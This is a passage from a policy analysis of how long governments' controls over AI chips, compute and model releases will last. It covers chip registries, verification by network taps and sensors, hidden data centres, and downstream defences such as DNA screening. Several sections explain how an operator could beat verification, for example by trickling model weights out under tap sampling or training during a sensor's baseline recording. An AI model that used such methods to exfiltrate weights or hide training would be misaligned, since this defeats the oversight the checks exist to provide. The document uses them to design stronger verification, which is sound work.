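The closing range in this table is the time until a control stops doing most of what governments want from it. The ranges are based on the evidence in the earlier sections and a good deal of judgement.

| Control | What it can achieve | Best measure of weakening | Rough closing range | What could reverse the trend | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting one closed model to chosen users | Time for defenders to prepare | GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in 143 days | 4–8 months per capability | Later open releases | Medium |
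| Ordering a developer to suspend a model | Ends access within hours | Open models trail by 4–8 months | Months for one capability, years for the newest | Open developers falling behind | Medium for months, low for years |
| Blocking distillation | Slows followers | Distillation may cut followers' compute needs about fourfold | Already leaky; a full block might add 6–15 months | Better account checks, hidden reasoning | Low |
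| Fixed training-compute thresholds | Advance notice of large runs | Compute for a fixed capability falls 3- to 60-fold a year | 7 months to 2 years per tenfold margin | Regular revision | High on direction, low on rate |
| Tracking chips already sold | Shows who could train or run large models | About 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 | Partly gone; perhaps 2–5 years for the rest | Registries, inspections, location checks | Low |
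| Spotting large training runs | Leads officials to frontier developers | Largest pooled run used a thousandth of Grok 4's compute | About 2 years for Grok 4's level; 2031 or later for the frontier | Slower growth in pooled runs | Low |
| Limiting China's chips and chipmaking machines | Reduces China's total computing power | China makes 2–5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia | 2030–2035 for 7 nm-class chips, 2035–2040 for EUV | Joint controls on components | Low to medium |
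| Chinese licensing of new models | Could delay open releases | None yet; Beijing proposed it in October 2026 | Until developers elsewhere publish equal models | Not applicable | Very low |
| US supercomputer licences (historical) | Kept fast computers from rivals | Licence level doubled about once a year | Roughly a decade from 1992 | Nothing did | High |

The controls that last only months apply to one model or one capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the 4-to-7-month lag in cyber ability for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Tighter limits on access to American models might lengthen that lag. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They have not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

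Controls that last a few years depend on where the chips are and how many a training run needs. Estimates of how long controls will last are least certain for chips already sold. Smuggled chips are already beyond control, but the large data centres that hold most of the world's AI computing power will stay easy to find.

Chipmaking controls last longest because EUV machines are hard to copy. They are also the slowest to take effect, so if a sudden danger arose in the early 2030s, the controls a government still had might take years to work.

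Some quick leverage would remain even then, because the largest developers tend to reach new capabilities first, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports a timed test by Z.ai in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so the extra time helped Mythos 5 more. Nobody has verified these results, but Z.ai had no reason to flatter its competitor. The US government could still influence who used Mythos 5 after anyone could download GLM-5.3, but that would not protect people from attacks for which GLM-5.3 was good enough.

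### Barnett's argument in *The Closing Window*

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest case for early action in *The Closing Window*, a June 2026 paper. He wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI development in case they later decide that the risks are unacceptable, but he does not ask them to halt it now.

The restraint he has in mind is demanding and builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). States would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that could undermine the threshold, and let rival states verify their compliance. People could keep using existing models.

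The plan concentrates on training because running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch small clusters too. The developer could delete the model's weights but could not prove to a rival state that no copies remained. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could do enough AI research to produce a more dangerous successor.

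He lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, in four groups, and judges how reversible each would be.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | — |
| Training thresholds | — | Distributed training; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer inference |
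| Dangerous models | — | — | Development; release of the weights; release of models that can operate without people |
| Politics | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | — |

Barnett also maps how these developments could cause or worsen one another. For example, untracked chips make distributed training and better algorithms more dangerous because people have more unmonitored hardware to use them on. Eight of the other fourteen developments could lead directly to someone creating a catastrophically dangerous model, which could then lead to its release.

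Some controls weaken each other as they fail. If states refuse inspections, chips become harder to track, and when many chips are untracked, states are less willing to rely on inspections. A new government could reverse a refusal to admit inspectors, but chips hidden in the meantime would be difficult to recover.

The argument for acting early rests on what Barnett calls points of no return, which governments might recognize only after passing them. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do, so he recommends acting before the evidence is clear. In response to people who would rather wait and pause later, *An International Agreement* similarly argues that limits should be conservative because researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

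A recent case gives this argument some support. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model, so officials can be late even when they know what to measure.

But uncertainty about a point of no return does not show that it is near. It may be decades away, or governments may already have passed it, in which case acting now would achieve little. Barnett gives no probabilities or dates for the fifteen developments. His conclusion depends on his claim that the first steps would cost relatively little today. That claim is more plausible for keeping records of chips than for restricting who may buy them.

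### A simple expected-value test

Suppose that a control costs C to build, whether the government does so now or later. Let p be the probability that the government will one day need the control and be willing to use it, and q the probability that by then it will be too late to build. If the government needs the control and cannot have it, the loss is L. Then

cost of acting now = C

expected cost of waiting = p × [(1 − q) × C + q × L]

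Acting now is cheaper if

L / C > 1 + (1 − p) / (p × q)

For example, suppose a chip registry costs $1 billion, p is 20% and q is 50%. If the loss would be $50 billion, waiting has an expected cost of $5.1 billion, so the government should act now. If the loss would be only $5 billion, waiting has an expected cost of $0.6 billion and is the better choice. The two options have the same expected cost when the loss is nine times the cost of the registry. The next table gives this break-even ratio for other values of p and q.

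| Chance of needing the control (p) | 10% chance it will be gone (q) | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 191 | 39 | 22 |
| 20% | 41 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 11 | 3 | 2.1 |

Waiting is better when the control is expensive, the government will probably never need it, or the option will probably still be available later. A cheap measure against a possible catastrophe, such as a registry, passes the test even in the least favourable cell, because a disaster could easily cost more than 191 times as much as the registry. A measure that held back the whole AI industry might fail the test.

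Winter and Bullock (2026) make a bolder version of this argument in *Radical Optionality*. They say that a 5% chance of helping with transformative AI would justify the cost a thousand times over, even if the money were otherwise wasted. For a $1 billion programme, that implies a benefit of $20 trillion if it helps. A benefit that large is conceivable for a technology as important as they have in mind, but it is an assumption. They apply the argument only to measures that would hardly slow innovation.

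How quickly a control weakens is a poor guide to how urgent it is to act. A compute threshold weakens quickly, but lawmakers can lower the number next year about as easily as this year, so waiting does little lasting harm. A chip sold without any record may stay unrecorded for as long as it works, so chip records are more urgent than a new threshold. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines will probably still exist in 2030, so governments are less likely to lose the option of using it as a control if they delay briefly.

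Preparation time raises q for every control. Winter and Bullock point out that a government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. If it started only once the danger was obvious, it might still have the legal authority to intervene but nobody able to do so competently.

Delay can also increase L. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harms of waiting often multiply, because a failure in one connected system spreads to others, while the burdens of early safeguards usually add up. How far this holds depends on how closely AI systems are tied to power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The harms of early regulation can also grow over time. Winter and Bullock think heavy regulation of nuclear power, for example, kept people dependent on polluting fuels and probably led to hundreds of thousands of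 early deaths.

### When early rules miss their target

In 1980, David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology.

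The dilemma is an argument against early rules as well as late ones. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress's attempt to regulate home taping. Personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. A rule about training compute could also become obsolete if developers get most of their gains from inference.

The earlier example assumed that a control built now would work. Suppose instead that an early version has a 60% chance of failing, and that a later one, designed with more knowledge, always works. If the possible loss is $50 billion, the expected cost of waiting is still $5.1 billion. The expected cost of acting now is $7 billion if the government gets only one attempt, because a failed version leaves it unprotected, but about $4.1 billion if it can notice the failure and try again.

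Early action can therefore be worthwhile even when the first version will probably fail, if the government can correct it. But Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist, and the MTOPS limits and unchanged compute thresholds support their warning. Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable and favoured governance that adapts to new evidence.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) suggests a similar approach for business investment. It models a firm that can adopt AI fully now, wait, or run a small pilot. Faster progress can make full adoption today less attractive, especially if the firm cannot easily upgrade what it installs. A pilot can beat both alternatives when it teaches the firm skills it can use with later systems. Governments face different incentives, but a chip registry or a testing team is similar to a pilot, because what officials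 learn from it remains useful if the rules change.

Winter and Bullock similarly want governments to gather information and build expertise now and to leave strict regulation until the risks are clearer. They think an international ban on frontier development would be bad policy, whereas Barnett wants to keep that kind of restraint available. But all three favour more reporting by developers and better testing by governments.

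### The costs of using and concentrating control

Using a control can make it weaken sooner. Chinese fabs began to test domestic lithography machines after losing access to foreign ones, and the June order made allied governments worry about depending on American models. This is a better argument against using controls often than against preparing them early. A registry gives buyers less reason than an export ban does to look for another supplier, because it does not cut anybody off.

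How a restriction ends may also affect how customers respond. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the government restored access to Anthropic's models in stages, based on evidence, and that current legal provisions for stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect this kind of restoration. Customers can plan around an interruption more easily if they know what would end it.

A more serious objection is that measures to keep AI controllable also concentrate power. Barnett wants chip production to stay concentrated, and whoever controls it could use that control for other purposes. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* but counts the concentration of power among his main concerns. He worries less about national regulators, since they can regulate AI without building it, just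 as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival states have no neutral body to regulate them, so the country that enforces the limits might also control the most capable AI.

Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to be abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries. They argue that some capacity is much harder to abuse, such as skill at testing models, which gives a government little power over its citizens. This argument is weaker for a system that tracks every large cluster of chips, because officials could use its records to decide who may compete.

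Restraint has other drawbacks too. Carlsmith notes that it could let authoritarian countries catch up, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Even a perfectly run pause would delay the benefits of safe AI. He puts the background risk of death at about 0.75% a year for an average person, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year for humanity. He estimates that a pause is worth continuing while each year of it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years would probably meet that standard.

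Restraint might not last much longer than that. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the leading developers paused and progress elsewhere continued at that rate, a group with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic research, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

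How quickly the controls weaken matters only if governments might use them. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks, although the Fable 5 episode briefly drew their attention. Its author runs a think tank that works to persuade policymakers, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. If the author is right, governments are unlikely to use the controls today (p is low), and better tracking would do little to raise p.

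Support for restraint has grown within the industry. *The Law of Stop* reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinated checks on capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Governments have not committed to anything comparable, but their willingness to do so could rise quickly after a serious incident, leaving little time to build what they would need.

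### Whether earlier warnings were right

Some past warnings that a control was about to disappear look premature. Training over the internet is the clearest case. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on such training staying far behind the frontier, and so far it has. Transformer reported in March 2025 that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible, but that several small data centres might train one together. Later work by Google and by volunteer groups fits that assessment.

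Other forecasts overestimated how much time governments had. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on two tests in less than half the time that earlier trends implied. News of China's own DUV machines was also a reason to bring forward a forecast made only a month earlier.

The 1995 supercomputer forecast was fairly accurate, since the licence level the US government announced in February 2000 roughly matched it. The forecasting record includes errors in both directions, and it justifies a lower estimate of q for pooled training but not for restrictions on cyber capabilities.

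## Building governance that lasts beyond today's control over chips and developers

A government can test how durable an AI measure is by asking whether it would still work if chips were widespread and capable models were free to download. International checks on what chips compute would mostly fail, because inspectors have to know where nearly all the chips are. Duties on developers would still bind large companies at home but would do little about a model published abroad. Faster software repairs, screening of DNA orders and better-protected infrastructure would still work, because they don't depend on limiting who has the AI.

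| When the measure needs a chokepoint | Examples | With widespread chips and free models |
|---|---|---|
| All the time | Verifying what chips compute | Covers only the chips that owners declare or inspectors find |
| While a government sets it up | Audits, incident reports, evaluators inside companies, government testing teams | Still covers large domestic developers; testing teams can examine any published model |
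| Never | Software patching, DNA-order screening, infrastructure protection | Still works, but needs upkeep as attackers improve |

### Verifying what chips compute

If rival states agreed to limit AI training, each would need a way to check that the others complied. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into four checks. A government has to show that its declared models came from the training it describes, that they meet the agreed rules, that its known data centres did no other work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A state can cheat by getting past any one of these checks, so verification is only as reliable as the weakest of them.

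They propose six layers of evidence. In principle, each layer could support all four checks on its own.

| Layer | What it would provide | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A protected log of what each chip ran | Basic versions on sale for cloud security | A rival may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | A record of data moving between chips or out of the site | Published designs; a firm is building a one-rack pilot | Analysis must not leak secrets |
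| Physical sensors | Power or current readings to compare with declared work | Laboratory tests | Operators may disguise their work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start now | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Already in use | Hard for third parties to confirm |

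The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to find ways around the technical layers until engineers substantially improve them. Scher and Thiergart likewise think most verification methods need years of research, though inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology.

All of this concerns large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. The limit protects small users from intrusion, but it also means the system would miss someone running a few copies of a dangerous model.

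### How a network tap would expose undeclared work

A network tap copies or records the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how taps could check a whole data centre without showing its secrets to a rival:

1. Taps sit on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world.
2. A device calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of data and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state.
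3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. The inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure cluster that both sides have approved.
5. That cluster repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same data.

If the operator has misreported a share p of the records and the inspectors check k of them at random, then

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

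If one record in a thousand were false, inspectors making 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false one. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much data the site handles.

But one record in a thousand can be a lot of data. A typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre can carry about 1,080 terabytes a day, and the weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte. An operator could smuggle out the model in about 0.1% of a day's traffic. If it spread the file evenly over 100 days, the share of false records would fall to about 0.001%, and 3,200 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding any of it. Inspectors would need to make about 3,200 checks every day to restore the chance to 95%.

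The taps also monitor what leaves the site, so they would not directly stop an undeclared training run inside it. An operator could use the resulting model there and send out only small amounts of text. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps between the chips to address this.

Sensors could also help detect hidden AI training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current flowing into a single AI chip and could tell hidden training from declared work with few false alarms. However, the method compares the chip's current with an earlier recording of permitted work, so an operator who secretly trained a model during that recording could stop the sensor from detecting hidden training without setting off an alarm.

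Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that needs only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to send text to users but too little to exchange training updates. But the compression methods used to train Covenant-72B over the internet already reduce how much data training needs to exchange, and Ansari cites a warning that such limits may therefore lose their value.

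### How long deployment would take

The technical layers have barely moved beyond demonstrations. Amodo, a hardware company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which used code that the parties could inspect before running it. Both are useful, but neither tests a system against a government trying to defeat it.

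Ansari cites a timetable under which devices that measure a chip's computing would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035 if work began in early 2027. Ansari estimates that concentrated chipmaking will let governments require such hardware until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are rough, but they leave little room for delay.

Devices that attach to existing chips or data centres could arrive sooner. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends systems that could be fitted quickly to existing data centres. Funding such systems looks like the best use of limited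 money because they would cover the chips already installed there.

Such a system doesn't have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that tampering should cost companies more than compliance and should leave evidence when a government does it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works on a similar principle. A government might alter a few chips in a laboratory undetected, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. The greater danger is a backdoor added at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

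### Hidden data centres

Finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as training gets cheaper. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that inspectors can monitor a known chip and factories can record a new one, however many chips a violation takes. But a small data centre is hard to find because it looks much like other buildings.

| Size, in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
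|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the table applies only if the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think we can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

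A site of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a fourteenth of the compute used for Grok 4. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a site of this size could train a model as capable as Grok 4 about two and a half years from now. If it falls sixteenfold a year, the site could do so about one year from now.

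Verification should remain workable longer for the newest models. Frontier training compute has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). While that continues, a state trying to overtake the leaders in secret would probably need either a site too large to hide or many small sites working together.

Better records of chip production would also make the search easier. If factories recorded every new chip and governments tracked it to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of an agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal for verifying computation, acknowledges that its system would fail if a government could build data centres without the other side knowing.

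### The political obstacles to inspection

AMC Insights (2026) proposes a new body that borrows from the organisations that enforce the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. It would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud activity, and unusual computing would automatically trigger an inspection. The proposal doesn't rely on governments to make accusations because, in the past, they have not demanded inspections of countries with a powerful ally.

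The United States and China are far from agreeing to anything like this. In September they discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that it was not yet working in mid-November. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

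A channel for warnings is much easier to set up than inspections and would still be useful after chips had spread. Either government could use it to report an attack carried out with an open-weight model, no matter who had published the model.

### Duties on developers and government testing teams

Most current AI laws work through the few companies that build frontier models. The laws' start dates are close together, but capabilities spread quickly enough that a year's difference matters.

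| Measure | Start | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement of the AI Act | August 2026 | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Nobody; the companies that signed it did so voluntarily |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers |
| Illinois's audits | 2028 | Frontier developers covered by the state's law |

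If the recent lag of open-weight models in cyber ability holds, one should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. New York's law takes effect at the start of that period, and Illinois's audits begin at least eight months after the period ends. The audits can still improve how companies handle later models, but they come too late to affect the spread of this one.

The EU has the best chance of regulating an open-weight developer abroad. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, and the exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. If the European Commission classified GLM-5.3 as a systemic-risk model, it could demand documents from Z.ai, fine it and restrict the model on the European market. But the Commission could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and a company with few European customers might ignore a fine.

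American states have less reach. California's threshold is still above the largest known Chinese training runs. New York and Illinois can impose duties on companies that do business there, but would struggle to enforce those duties against a developer that only posts weights online from China. The White House accord covers only the companies that signed it.

These measures are still worth having. Large developers will probably keep reaching new capabilities first, so an audit or a safety report can show what open-weight models will be able to do several months later. Evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei proposed in September, could give earlier notice because they would see models before release. That information is useful only if it reaches the people who protect hospitals, banks and laboratories.

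Government testing teams are the most durable of these institutions. A team needs permission to test an unreleased model, but it can download an open-weight one and start the same day. CAISI tested GLM-5.3 this way, but took almost three weeks to publish its assessment. A team with its tests and computers ready could shorten that delay without any new law.

Incident reporting can also outlast the present concentration of developers if the law requires more kinds of organizations to report. A developer knows little about how other people use a model it has published. Hospitals, software companies and cloud providers that suffer an attack may know more. A rule that requires reports only from developers will miss a growing share of incidents as people move to models they run themselves.

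In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose shared standards for deciding when a developer may publish a model's weights. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions, and developers might give some weights only to verified users. The standards would apply before publication, which is the right time to act, but they would need the cooperation of every country with a leading open-weight developer. Özcan and colleagues also want more research on removing dangerous knowledge from models before release, although critics say current methods damage useful abilities or are easy to reverse.

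### Defences that work whoever has the model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling how models are built and shared becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that society also needs ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. Özcan and colleagues give stronger security for critical infrastructure and stricter screening of DNA orders as examples.

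DNA screening shows how such a defence works. Laboratories often order the DNA they need from specialist suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders follows roughly these steps:

1. The customer sends the sequence it wants.
2. The supplier's software compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
3. If the software finds a close match, a specialist looks at what the sequence does.
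4. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it.
5. The supplier then fills the order or refuses it.

An AI model might help somebody plan an attack, but that person would still need physical material. Screening can block an order for that material whether the advice came from a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

For a customer who picks a supplier at random,

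chance of stopping a dangerous order = share of suppliers that screen × share of dangerous orders that screening detects

If 90% of suppliers screened orders and their systems detected 95% of dangerous ones, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have about an 86% chance of being caught. But an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening entirely, so getting the last 10% to take part would matter more than raising detection from 95% to 99%.

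Screening can also become less effective. AI tools for biological design may produce sequences that look unlike anything on the list but function similarly, so suppliers need software that predicts what a sequence does. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory may let customers avoid screening unless manufacturers build it in. DNA screening does not require control over AI, but it depends on a chokepoint in another industry. Governments would have to keep updating the list, testing the software and bringing new suppliers into the system.

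Protecting infrastructure depends less on any supplier. A water company can keep the computers that run its pumps separate from its office network, store backups offline and train staff to operate the pumps by hand. These precautions limit the damage from an attack even if the attacker has an excellent model. They become less effective if the company connects more equipment to the internet, stops practising manual operation or gives an AI system control of the pumps.

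Software patching helps for the same reason and also needs upkeep. The biggest gains would probably come from paying maintainers of widely used free software to handle reports and from replacing equipment that no longer receives updates.

None of these defences covers every danger. They work best when an attack has to pass through something a defender owns, such as a computer network or a DNA supplier, and less well when it doesn't. A defence built for known attacks may also miss a new one. Governments therefore still have a reason to preserve some control over the most capable models while they strengthen these defences.

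### What to build first

The order should depend on what a government would lose by waiting, how long the work takes and whether it can correct mistakes later.

1. **Record chips.** Governments should record new AI chips at the factory and ask owners to declare existing ones, because nobody may be able to trace an unrecorded chip later. Ansari also recommends starting now on common standards for registries and on identity checks for large cloud customers. In November the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The partners include Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based.
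2. **Develop verification equipment.** Funding should begin at the same time, since new chip features could take eight years to become widespread. Taps and other devices for existing data centres should come first, followed by secure clusters for repeating declared work. Independent teams should try to defeat all of them before any treaty relies on them.
3. **Strengthen downstream defences.** This work is urgent for a different reason. The adaptation buffer for cyber ability is too short to replace old equipment or bring every DNA supplier into a screening system. The investment would be useful even if the forecasts about AI proved wrong.
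4. **Build testing teams and reporting channels.** Leading developers currently have reasons to cooperate, and there are few of them to deal with. Governments should use that access to train evaluators and to agree on how warnings reach defenders. They should also prepare to test open-weight models within days of publication.

Precise compute thresholds can wait if officials have the power to change them quickly. Detailed licensing rules and a permanent international inspectorate can also wait, but governments should settle early what evidence an inspectorate would need. Ansari warns against passing laws that assume unfinished technology already works, because companies could not comply with them and officials could not enforce them.

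Remote off-switches for chips are the least urgent measure. They would take years to develop, attackers might learn to trigger them, and whichever government held the keys could shut down another country's computers. Records, inspections and testing would give a government much of the information it needs without giving it that power.
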